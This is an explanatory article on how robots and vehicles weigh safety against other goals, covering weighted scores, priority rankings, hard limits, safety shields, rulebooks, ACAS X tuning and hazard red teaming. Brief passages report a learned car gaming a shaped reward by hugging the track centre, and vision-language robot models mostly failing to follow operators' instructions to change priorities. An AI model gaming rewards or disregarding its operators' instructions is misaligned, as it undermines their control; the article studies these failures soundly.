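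Minimising the largest weighted cost can reach every Pareto-optimal path under some choice of weights, but it takes more computing than minimising the weighted sum. On a map made of separate points, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large map, whereas the weighted sum has fast methods. In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) cut the computing time to between a tenth and a hundredth of what earlier planners of this kind needed, with paths of similar quality. They also proved that, with n criteria and the same weights, the path with the lowest weighted sum has a largest weighted cost at most n times the best achievable. Among the three routes, that path's largest weighted cost is 9 and the best achievable is 6, a ratio of 1.5 where the limit is 2.

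None of this puts safety first. The robot chose the side passage to save time, even though it carries six times the risk of the back corridor.

### Why no weight is large enough

People who want safety to come first have in mind a priority ranking, in which the robot compares risk first and considers delay only when two actions are equally risky. They may be tempted to give safety an enormous weight instead.

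When costs are whole numbers with a known maximum, a large enough weight on risk prevents a shorter delay from making up for a higher risk. If risk and delay both run from 0 to 9, the sum 10 × risk + delay works like a two-digit number. Risk 3 with delay 9 costs 39, and risk 4 with no delay costs 40, so the option with the lower risk has the lower total however long the delay. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*. With N criteria in order of priority and no cost above M, criterion i gets the weight (M + 1)^(N − i).

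The recipe fails once costs can take any value. Risk 3 with delay 9 still totals 39, but risk 3.01 with no delay totals 30.1, so the robot takes the extra risk. A risk weight of 1,000 corrects this choice, but the robot would still prefer risk 3.001 with no delay, which totals 3,001, to risk 3 with delay 9, which totals 3,009. Razzaq and colleagues prove that no formula that gives each action a single number, whether or not it is a sum, can represent a strict priority ranking over continuous costs.

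Economists have known this since Gérard Debreu used the same ranking as an example in 1954. The standard argument starts by assuming that such a score exists. At any given level of risk, an action with no delay would have to score higher than one with a minute's delay, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Every riskier action would have to score below that gap and every safer one above it, so the gaps for different levels of risk could not overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, such as 17/40, so every level of risk would have a fraction of its own. But risk can take any real value in a range, and there are more such values than fractions, so the score cannot exist.

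This objection is weaker for real robots because a computer stores only a limited number of values. A large enough weight could therefore imitate the ranking if the computer kept enough digits, but it would also share the ranking's defect. Razzaq and colleagues point out that two paths from a planner working with continuous movements almost never have exactly the same score. The robot would therefore decide almost everything on risk, often on differences far smaller than the error in its predictions, and delay would almost never affect the choice.

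Their remedy is a tolerance. The planner keeps every path whose risk is within a small amount of the lowest it has found, and chooses the quickest of those. With two criteria, the chosen path can exceed the lowest risk by no more than the tolerance, apart from the planner's own error. With three or more, the result can be arbitrarily bad on the last criterion. Suppose a hospital ranks risk first, alarm to patients second and delay third, with a tolerance of 1 on risk and on alarm. Lower scores are better. One path scores 0 on risk, 5 on alarm and 0 on delay, and another scores 0.9, 1 and 50. A strict ranking picks the first path because it is less risky. With the tolerance, both paths pass on risk, but the planner eliminates the first on alarm and chooses the second, and it would do the same if the second path's delay were 5,000.

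### Hard limits

A hard limit removes an action from consideration, whatever its score. If the hospital prohibits any pass with an expected harm above 0.002, the robot may no longer pass the patient at full speed, which has an expected harm of 0.003. It may still pass slowly, with an expected harm of 0.001, or stop, and it uses the weighted score to choose between those two. A hard limit can also lead the robot to the compromise among the three routes, which the weighted sum did not select. If the hospital allows a risk of up to 7 and the robot takes the quickest route within that limit, it takes the side passage.

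The limit would also have stopped the robot from passing at full speed after the designer stretched the safety scale, added throughput or made the weights equal, because none of those changes affects the expected harm. It would not have protected against a wrong prediction, such as the Cruise taxi's prediction that the woman was beside it.

A robot that minimises only time will take any risk below the limit that makes it faster. Using the weighted score to choose among the actions within the limit avoids this, because lower risk still raises an action's score.

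Limits that apply to a whole trip are harder for a planner to handle. Razzaq and colleagues show that a common type of planner, which stores only the best path to each place, can miss a permitted route. Suppose a trip has a risk limit of 10 and has to go through one doorway. A short path to the doorway uses 8 units of risk, a longer one uses 3, and the rest of the trip uses at least 4. A planner that stores only the shorter path finds no permitted route because its total is at least 12, although the longer path allows a total of 7. Razzaq and colleagues avoid this by having the planner store several paths to each place.

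Sometimes no action meets the limit. If a pedestrian steps in front of a car, the car may hit the pedestrian even if it brakes, and may hit an oncoming vehicle if it swerves. Wongpiromsarn told Iowa State University that a system divided into hard and soft constraints can then only report that the problem is unsolvable, even though the car has to do something. This is a fair criticism of a limit used alone, but designers can decide in advance what the system does when no action meets the limit. Geisslinger and colleagues lifted their planner's risk limit in that case. Many safety filters instead use an emergency manoeuvre fixed beforehand.

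### Safety filters

A safety filter enforces hard limits in a separate program from the one that scores the robot's actions. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a design from a Chinese robotics company. Its proposer, which may include a learned policy, generates 8 or 16 short sequences of movements. For each sequence, a neural network predicts how far it would advance the task over the next two seconds and how likely it is to cause a collision or leave the robot stuck, among other outcomes. A weighted sum combines these predictions into a single score, where lower is better.

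The filter, called a shield, then tests each candidate against eight fixed conditions. These cover collisions with mapped obstacles, speed, balance and forbidden areas, among other things, and none of them involves machine learning. The robot carries out only the first part of the best-scoring candidate that passes all eight, then repeats the procedure.

One condition is that the robot must still be able to stop safely after the part of the plan it carries out. A filter that checked only the next movement for collisions could let the robot move towards a wall so fast that no later movement could avoid hitting it.

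If no candidate passes, the robot works through a fixed list of fallbacks. It first tries a braking manoeuvre that engineers have already checked. It can then back up to the last position from which it had a permitted action, ask for a larger set of candidates, or hand control to a person.

Zhong and colleagues also explain why they did not rely on a huge penalty for collisions. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and an action has an even chance of causing a collision. If the network predicts that chance accurately, it adds 500 to the action's total penalty. If the network wrongly predicts a chance of 1 in 10,000, it adds only 0.1, and the action may have the lowest total. The shield would reject the action whatever probability the network predicted, as long as the obstacle was on the map.

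They tested the design on simulated object-handling tasks, with 600 attempts for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Task completed | Collision | Robot stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suggestion, no checks | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Score only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Shield, then random choice | 31% | 7% | 22% |
| Shield and score | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The shield alone prevented most collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. Adding the score to the shield cut the stuck rate to 9 per cent and raised the task completion rate by 7 percentage points, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.014). Adding the shield to the score raised completion by only 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and Zhong and colleagues treat that as a weakness in their case. Collisions are more relevant to safety, and adding the shield to the score reduced them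 from 9 per cent of attempts to 3 per cent, or from about 54 attempts to 18, a drop far too large to attribute to chance.

The arrangement that chose at random among actions the shield had passed had nearly twice as many collisions as the one that applied the shield to the proposer's own suggestions. The actions that passed were therefore not equally safe, and a robot still needs a score that counts risk to choose among them.

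The guarantee is only that each action meets the eight conditions. Zhong and colleagues say it doesn't cover hazards such as a transparent obstacle, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. The simulated tasks also left out people walking about and the severity of each collision, and there was no trial on a real robot.

Speed is a strong practical reason to keep the filter separate. On the robot's own computer, the shield took 14 milliseconds, while the full scoring process typically took 590, long enough for a hospital robot moving at 1 metre per second to travel about 60 centimetres. The shield can keep checking actions while the robot waits for new scores, or if the scoring program fails.

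### Rulebooks

A rulebook keeps the idea of priority but also specifies what the robot should do when it must break a rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed the method for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. In their method, no problem counts as impossible, because a car whose options are all terrible still has to take the least terrible one.

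Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed limit might multiply the seconds spent above the limit by the largest excess. A rule against hitting people might measure the energy that a collision transfers to their bodies. Under that rule, braking hard would have reduced the violation by Uber's car in Tempe even when it could no longer avoid the woman.

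In the rulebook, one rule may have priority over another, rank equally with it, or not be compared with it at all. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. If all the rules are in a single order, this is a priority ranking.

In one example, a car can't stop before an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double line. The rule against collisions has priority over the rule about the line, so the car crosses. If an oncoming vehicle occupies the other lane, both choices end in a collision. For this case, Censi and colleagues suggest giving priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault over avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. The result is clear but depends heavily on the order of the rules, since the same ranking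 would make a car accept a severe collision caused by someone else in order to avoid a slight one that was its own fault.

Regulators and manufacturers can each write part of a rulebook. In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car faces an obstacle and can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary on a shorter or a longer path. Getting past has the highest priority, so all three ways past rank above stopping. Path length has the lowest priority, and the shorter path across the boundary ranks above the longer one. The rulebook does not rank lane keeping against clearance from the obstacle, so it leaves open whether squeezing past is better than crossing. A manufacturer can settle this by ranking lane keeping higher, which makes the car squeeze past, or clearance higher, which makes it cross. The example also ranks getting past above clearance, so a rulebook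 puts safety first only if its writers rank it first.

A manufacturer may rank two rules that had no priority between them, add a new rule at the bottom, or merge rules of equal rank. Censi and colleagues prove that these changes never reverse a preference that the original rulebook settled. A regulator could therefore put avoiding harm to people and property first and let manufacturers decide the rest. Merging can use a weighted sum, so weights can still matter within a rank even though lower-ranked rules can never outweigh higher-ranked ones.

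### Braking or swerving when the outcome is uncertain

The original rulebooks compared outcomes that had already happened. That works for reviewing an accident, but a robot must choose an action before it knows the result. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends rulebooks to actions with uncertain results and works through an example.

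A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them enters the road whatever the car does. There is a further 9 in 1,000 chance that somebody crosses if the car slows at all, because they think it is giving way, and another 1 in 100 chance that somebody crosses only if it brakes hard. The severity of a collision is measured as the square of the speed at impact. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions above lane keeping, and lane keeping above traffic flow and comfort, which it does not compare with each other.

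| Action | Chance of a collision | Average collision cost | Worst-case collision cost | Metres out of lane | Cost to traffic flow | Cost to comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Swerve by a metre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This rulebook ranks braking to a stop above swerving. The two options tie on the collision rule, which has the highest priority, and braking is better on lane keeping, which comes next. Braking is worse for traffic flow and comfort, but both have lower priority. The car would therefore make an emergency stop rather than leave its lane by a metre, even though the pedestrians will almost certainly stay on the pavement.

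Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping speed does, and only a little less severe, although it seems the more cautious choice. Which option is riskier depends on the measure. Keeping speed has the lower average cost over all cases, and also over the worst 1 per cent, at 22.5 against 175. Over the worst 0.1 per cent, slowing gently has the lower average cost, at 175 against 225. The two options are equal at about the worst 0.13 per cent, and very few people approving a car would have an opinion about that figure.

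Each rule also gets a threshold. If ρ is the risk of an action under a rule and γ is the acceptable level, the rule counts only the excess:

excess = max(ρ − γ, 0)

Wongpiromsarn introduced thresholds so that the robot would ignore tiny gains on the highest-priority rule and consider the lower-priority rules. Any of the four actions can rank best, depending on the thresholds.

| Acceptable collision risk | Acceptable lane departure | Best action |
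|---|---|---|
| A 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision | None | Keep speed |
| A worst-case impact at 14 metres per second | None | Slow gently |
| None | None | Brake to a stop |
| None | 1 metre | Swerve by a metre |

Every row uses the same order of rules, so agreeing on the order settles very little. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no action is best for everyone, but that a rulebook at least makes the reasons for a choice visible. The threshold that favours keeping speed is also less strict than it sounds. A car that accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision with each such group, and passed 50 groups a day, would hit somebody about every three weeks.

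The probabilities are invented, and the example has no other traffic. If a car brakes hard for no visible reason, the car behind might hit it, and an oncoming car would change the case for swerving. Wongpiromsarn took the idea from an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen into the road.

Thresholds also make the robot treat any action that meets all of them as optimal, even if another carries much less risk. A designer could correct this by repeating the collision rule at the bottom of the rulebook with a threshold of zero, so that lower risk at least breaks ties.

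### What the tests of rulebooks measured

In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), a simulated car had five seconds to merge into a gap between two others on a motorway. The other drivers reacted promptly, late, weakly or not at all. Avoiding collisions had the highest priority, followed by not forcing the driver behind to brake hard, keeping a three-second distance, and comfort. The planner estimated the risk under each of the first three rules from the worst 5 or 10 per cent of 200 simulated merges.

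The planner started from a smooth path that didn't account for the other cars and made the driver behind brake harder than the threshold allowed. Within 22 milliseconds it found a path that met the thresholds for collisions, braking and distance, and reduced the excess discomfort from 0.60 to 0.40. That is fast enough to plan 20 times a second, but it doesn't include the time needed to compute the risk estimates. The planner used about 370 estimates, which would require about 74,000 simulated merges if each estimate needed all 200. Wongpiromsarn expects a neural network to supply the estimates in practice, but the proof that the path is close to optimal assumes the estimates are exact.

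The thresholds were looser than the names of the rules suggest. The rule on distance allowed an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst tenth of cases, which leaves a gap of one second. The collision threshold allowed an average overlap between cars of 1.5 centimetres in the worst 5 per cent of merges, or ten out of 200. It would have been met even if the cars overlapped by 15 centimetres in one of those ten merges, as long as there was no overlap in the other nine. The test did not include a planner with a weighted score, so it can't show which method would have merged more safely.

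Finding every plan that is optimal under a rulebook can take too long to be practical on a large map. Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, made the search more than 100 times faster by accepting approximate answers within a set tolerance, which applies even to the highest rule. In their illustration, with a tolerance of 100 per cent, a plan with a violation of 1.9 on that rule counts as no worse than one with a violation of 1. If the rule concerns injuries, an approver should know the tolerance as well as the order of the rules.

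### The case against absolute priority

Every movement carries some risk. Even in an empty corridor, someone could open a door and walk into the hospital robot, while a robot parked in its charging bay rarely hurts anyone. If safety has strict priority, a one-in-a-billion difference in risk outweighs any number of deliveries, and the robot never leaves the bay. In the corridor example, it would always stop for the patient, because stopping is the only option with no expected harm.

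Philosophers have raised the same problem for absolute moral rules. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith consider a rule against killing the innocent and a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody can be sure whether he is innocent. If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, the rule forbids nearly everything that might kill someone. If shooting is ruled out only when the chance of innocence is above some threshold, the rule can contradict itself. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and there are two such skiers, each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible, but shooting both carries a 7.8 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, which the rule forbids.

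Michael Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) extended the argument to every theory that gives some reasons absolute priority over others. If such a theory applies only when harm is certain, it hardly ever applies. If it applies to every risk, however small, it demands far too much. If it applies only above some threshold of risk, it faces the problem of the two skiers.

The same problem arises in setting a robot's risk threshold. Suppose the hospital allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury, and a delivery takes the robot past two patients, with a 0.8 in 100,000 chance of injuring each. If the limit applies to each pass, the robot may make the delivery. If it applies to the whole trip, the robot may pass either patient but not both, because the combined chance is about 1.6 in 100,000.

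In defence of absolute rules, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argued in 2008 that such rules protect individuals, so it is a mistake to add up risks to different people. On this view, the hospital would limit the risk to each patient, and the two passes would be acceptable. This is a sensible way to write the limit, but a patient who meets the robot 50 times over a stay of weeks would face a total risk of 1 in 2,500. The hospital would have to decide whether to limit each patient's risk per pass, per day or per stay.

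Thresholds do get the robot moving, but somebody has to choose them, and that means trading safety against usefulness, just as choosing a weight does. At 300 passes a day, a limit of 1 in 100,000 allows about one injury a year. A limit of 1 in a million allows about one in ten years, but the robot would stop more often and more blood would arrive late.

It still matters whether people or the robot make the trade-off. With a threshold, people make it once, in units they can discuss, and no later delivery can justify more risk than they agreed to. If the robot instead uses an uncapped sum, it makes the trade-off again on every cycle, and an unusually long delay can justify an unusually dangerous pass. The drawback of a threshold is that it treats nearly identical risks differently. A pass with a risk of 0.99 in 100,000 is acceptable for delivering routine samples, while one with a risk of 1.01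 in 100,000 is forbidden even when a patient is bleeding heavily, and no robot can estimate risk precisely enough to tell the two apart.

Blood that arrives late can also harm the bleeding patient, and ranking safety above punctuality doesn't help when both choices put somebody in danger. Someone has to weigh a small chance of knocking a patient over in the corridor against a small chance of a death in the operating theatre, usually by comparing the expected harm of each choice.

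## Testing the score before the robot acts on it

Once people have settled the weights and limits, the hospital can test the score on paper before the robot moves near anyone. The easiest test, which engineers call sensitivity analysis, is to change one number at a time and see whether the chosen action changes.

### Switching points

A switching point is the value of a weight at which the top-ranked action changes. To find it for two actions, take the safety mark that the more cautious action gains, Δs, and the punctuality mark that it loses, Δp. If the two weights add up to 1, the actions tie at a safety weight of

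w = Δp / (Δs + Δp)

For the hospital robot, full speed and passing slowly tie at a weight of 0.40/(0.20 + 0.40), or 2/3. Passing slowly and stopping tie at a weight of 0.50/(0.10 + 0.50), or 5/6. The robot passes slowly at any weight between 2/3 and 5/6.

The chosen weight of 0.7 is only 0.03 above the lower switching point and 0.13 below the upper one. The marks are uncertain too, and errors in them can also change which action scores best. If the true expected harm of every action is k times the prediction, correcting the marks has the same effect on the choice as multiplying the ratio of the two weights by k. That ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the switching points are at ratios of 2 and 5. Passing slowly is therefore the right choice under the hospital's weights only while k is between 0.86 and 2.14.

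Hardly anyone can predict the chance of a fracture that accurately. If the true harm could be anything from half to twice the prediction, either passing slowly or full speed might rank first with correct marks. Changing the weight helps only a little. At 0.76, midway between the switching points on the ratio scale, passing slowly still ranks first for errors up to a factor of 1.6 in either direction.

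Errors can also differ between actions. If the safety marks of the two passes each have an independent standard error of 0.05, the difference between their totals has a standard error of 0.7 × 0.05 × √2, or about 0.05. Passing slowly leads by 0.02, so there is only about a 66 per cent chance that it is the better of the two.

A near tie is harmless if the runner-up is just as good for the patient, for example passing at the same speed on the other side of the corridor. Here the runner-up has three times the expected harm, so a tester should report the narrow margin to whoever approves the robot. The tester should also repeat the calculation for many recorded encounters and count how many choices change when the weight moves by a small amount, such as 0.05. For the unsteady patient, the switching points are 0.57 and 0.77, so a weight of 0.7 makes the robot pass both patients slowly, but a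 small change in the weight either way would change its choice for at least one of them.

None of this can expose a missing criterion, because its weight is zero in every run.

### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues designed eight checks that a tester can apply to a score with little or no running of the robot. They tried the checks on 19 publications about cars that learn to drive from rewards, and examined ten in detail. Some counts cover fewer than ten publications because some publications or research teams did not supply enough information.

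| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of its outcome | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | A clearly worse trip scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| Indifference point | The score accepts too many accidents | 9 of 9 |
| Loophole | A learned trick earns points without doing the job | No blatant case |
| Missing criterion | An important outcome changes nothing | Not counted |
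| Redundant criterion | Two criteria measure one outcome | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted weights until the driving looked right | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | The publication leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

A score that fails any of the first four checks is faulty. Failing one of the other checks is a warning. Double counting, for example, may or may not change what the robot does.

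For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total. A designer can cause this by rewarding every metre of progress and penalising the collision too lightly. Rewarding progress can cause problems even without a crash. If points are proportional to distance covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient extends the preference check to many pairs of trips at once.

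A learning program may need hours of driving before it reaches a destination and scores any points. Designers therefore shape the reward by adding points for staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight. In one racing game, the car was rewarded for staying in the middle of the track, so it learned to do that and missed the fastest line through the bends.

These research projects were published by about 2020 and are poor evidence about the robotaxis now on the road. The trial-and-error result is the most likely to apply elsewhere, since Knox and colleagues heard informally that designers in other fields work the same way. If a designer adjusts weights until one learning program drives well on one set of streets, the weights may suit only that program and those streets.

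### Turning penalties into accident rates

An indifference point is the accident rate at which a score rates acting and not acting as equally good. Suppose a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 1,000. If p is the chance of success, the two choices are equal when

10p − 1,000(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 1,000/1,010, or 100 successful trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues assume that a crashed trip ends halfway, so with trips of 10 km the distance per crash is

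(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × 10 km = (100 + 0.5) × 10 km = 1,005 km

Even with a penalty 100 times the reward, this score favours sending out a car that crashes every 1,005 km over leaving it parked. The human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about one reportable crash every 396,000 km. The penalty would have to be about 396,000 points for the score to favour sending out only cars that crash no more often than those drivers.

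A driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would have been acceptable under even the strictest of the nine published rewards. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the teenager's crash risk by multiplying that of sober drivers of the same age by 37, but an error in that estimate could not explain a 2,000-fold difference.

The indifference point is the worst driving that still scores better than not driving. Driving better than that raises the score further, since every avoided crash earns points. Designers also have a practical reason to use small crash penalties. A learning program crashes constantly at first, so under a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its realistic value as the driving improves.

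The same calculation works on newer rewards. If staying parked earns nothing, Li and Okhrin's 25 points for an arrival and 15-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist would by themselves break even at six completed trips for every ten such collisions. Their separate limit on ethical cost strongly counters this trade-off, so the calculation doesn't show how the car drove. Any decision to approve such a car should therefore consider the limit as well as the reward.

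Expressing every criterion in money would make the penalties easier to defend, and Knox and colleagues point out that governments already publish some of the prices. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If a 10 km trip were worth $20 and deaths were the only cost, driving would break even at one death per 5.8 million km. The actual rate on American roads is about one per 129 million km, so even with an official price, driving could score as worthwhile at a far higher death rate than people now accept.

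For the hospital robot, the equivalent of staying parked is waiting. With the weights at 0.7 and 0.3, a slow pass scores better than waiting as long as its expected harm is below 0.0021. If all of that harm came from fractures, 0.0021 would correspond to one fracture in about 93,000 passes, or one every ten months at 300 passes a day.

### How engineers tested ACAS X

ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS system involved at Überlingen, is a well-documented case of engineers testing a score before relying on it for safety. RTCA, a US standards body for aviation electronics, accepted it as the next standard in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). Airlines have been slow to change over. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, identifies TCAS II as the version airlines currently use, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can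 AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) describes ACAS X as still in testing there. The evidence on ACAS X therefore comes mostly from simulation.

Once a second, ACAS X estimates the positions and movements of nearby aircraft, looks up a score for each possible advisory in a table, and shows the pilots the advisory with the lowest score. In an example an engineer gave to Flight Safety Foundation (2014), not alerting scored 0.8 and advising the pilots to level off scored 0.1, so the system advised levelling off.

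Engineers do not fill in the table by hand. They assign costs to events, supply a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and let a computer work backwards from the moment of a possible collision. If J(s) is the lowest expected cost from situation s onwards, then

J(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ follows. The computer repeats this calculation for every situation, moving back one time step each round. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that this takes about ten minutes on a desktop machine. Engineers can therefore change a cost and see the consequences the same day, whereas a small revision of the hand-written TCAS rules took nearly six years.

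The costs have to balance collisions against needless alerts. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) explains that excessive alerts can send an aircraft into the path of a third one and teach pilots to ignore the system. This is why a system that alerted pilots constantly, and early enough, would keep all aircraft apart only in theory. The Flight Safety Foundation example sets the cost of a near collision, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, at 1 and the cost of an alert at 0.01. With those two costs alone, an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

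*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of adjusting these costs. In each of nine rounds, engineers recomputed ACAS X's lookup table and ran it and TCAS through the same encounters. Near collisions are too rare to study from recordings, so the engineers generated millions of encounters from a statistical model built from nine months of US radar data. They also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted. The results table compares ACAS X with TCAS at the start and end of the process.

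| Measure | First round | Ninth round |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions | Substantially fewer | 59% fewer |
| Reversals of an earlier advisory | Nearly five times as many | About two-thirds fewer |
| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More | 28% fewer |

The first version already had fewer near collisions than TCAS, so it would have passed a test that measured only safety. Yet in one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The engineers found this by examining individual encounters. They raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which turned a weight into a hard limit. To discourage disruptive advice, they also added a criterion that measures the difference between the aircraft's current rate of climb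 and the advised rate.

With the final version of ACAS X, near collisions fell to 1.48 per cent of the number expected without any system, compared with 3.60 per cent for TCAS. ACAS X itself caused more than half of the remaining near collisions by moving an aircraft out of a safe path. Eliminating all of those would require the system to alert less often, and it would then prevent fewer of the near collisions that would happen without it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* lists the need for an acceptable alert rate, sensor noise and slow pilot responses among the reasons why the risk cannot reach zero.

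An earlier version issued 38 per cent more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the engineers had not modelled that procedure. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the procedure is seldom dangerous, so omitting it had seemed safe. The project later added a separate table for closely spaced approaches.

Stroeve argues that engineers who tune a system on a simulation may fit it to the simulation's assumptions, and that a test sharing those assumptions will not reveal this. The standard model assumes that pilots respond to the first advisory after exactly five seconds. When Stroeve simulated varied pilots and sensor errors together, near collisions were often more likely than the conventional method estimated. Differences between pilots also affected the results much more than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS X. The older comparison may well rank the two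 systems correctly, but the 1.48 per cent figure probably makes ACAS X look safer than it is.

In some of Stroeve's simulations, two remotely piloted aircraft that strictly followed the drone version's guidance could not get past each other because each kept giving way. A hospital with several robots should therefore test how they respond to one another as well as to people.

Outsiders cannot easily check the balance the engineers struck. The published standard for the airliner version defines 362 algorithms in 489 pages but omits the weights used to produce the table. RTCA distributes the finished table, so a laboratory can still test what the system does.

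### Searching for hazards nobody listed

The parallel runways were a known procedure, but some teams also look for hazards nobody has thought of. They use red teaming, in which one group attacks another group's plan. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues at NASA and the University of Michigan tried a version in which people and software do this together (*Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, 2025).

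The researchers start with a list of the situations a robot may face and the actions it can take. The red team first asks which combinations could really happen. It then challenges the assumptions behind each action. For "pass slowly", these might be that the patient stays on their own side and that nothing trails behind them. Finally, a simple chatbot presents broader questions, such as whether independent sources list failures in this field. ChatGPT proposed changes to the model, and one of the researchers kept two to five at each stage.

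The researchers tested the resulting models on 400 planning tasks in eight settings, from house cleaning to a Mars mission, with failures drawn from outside documents. The planner found a safe way to finish 350 of them. Results ranged from 50 out of 50 for household repairs to 32 out of 50 for a nuclear attack scenario. In a longer run on the Mars setting, new suggestions began to repeat earlier ones after about six rounds. The team may have found most of the hazards by then, or this chatbot and this researcher may just have been unable to produce more. The researchers did not compare the method with safety engineers working from an ordinary checklist, so the study does not establish how much the method adds.

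Two real robots were tested, each of which scored its possible responses to a hazard and chose the one with the highest score. One robot chose a suitable response in all seven of its trials and the other in three of its five. Both chose well whenever they had detected the hazard, and the failures came from a colour detector that missed hazards under some lighting. Even the perfect result is weak evidence, because a robot that failed 35 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding seven times in a row.

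### Checking that a change of priorities works

Raising a weight always changes the totals. Some household robots have no weights to raise, because a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, chooses the next action. An operator can try to change the model's priorities by telling it, for example, to put privacy first, but then has to test whether the instruction has any effect.

In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built such a test from 8,707 computer-generated household scenes, each with about seven possible actions. In one scene, a robot sees water spilled in a hallway and a woman crying against the wall. Cleaning the floor protects her from slipping, while comforting her meets a different need, and neither action is simply correct. By default, the ten models they tested tended to favour safety and people's routines over privacy.

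The researchers then named a value and asked the models for the action that served it. The models were right 65 to 80 per cent of the time when the value matched what they would have chosen anyway, but 13 to 25 per cent of the time when it conflicted. Picking at random would have scored about 20 per cent. Misunderstanding was only part of the problem, because even when a model could correctly name the value behind an action, it followed the instruction at most 29 per cent of the time.

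An owner may want a robot that won't give up safety on request, but also needs to be able to keep its camera out of a bathroom. Further training on these scenes raised one model's score in the conflicting cases from 18 to 78 per cent. However, the test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, and the model's score on a separate set of questions about values rose only from 48 to 54 per cent. Most of the ten models had only 2 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may follow such instructions better. A deployer can test any model by running the same scene under opposite instructions and checking that the action changes.

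### What each kind of test can establish

Field trials test the robot in real conditions, but they are slow to reveal rare events. If the chance of injury on each pass is p, the chance of n passes without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its robot injures fewer than one person in 100,000 passes, the hospital would need 300,000 passes without an injury. At 300 passes a day, that would take 1,000 days. For a limit of one injury in a million passes, it would take 27 years. For cars, where the average is one death per 80 million miles, it would take 240 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that they do no worse. A significant change to the software puts much of that evidence in doubt.

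Simulation avoids the wait for real-world results. *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, mentions billions of virtual flight hours. With that many hours, nearly all the remaining error comes from the simulation model rather than from chance. If no simulated patient trails a drip line, for example, even a million simulated passes provide no evidence about how the score handles drip lines.

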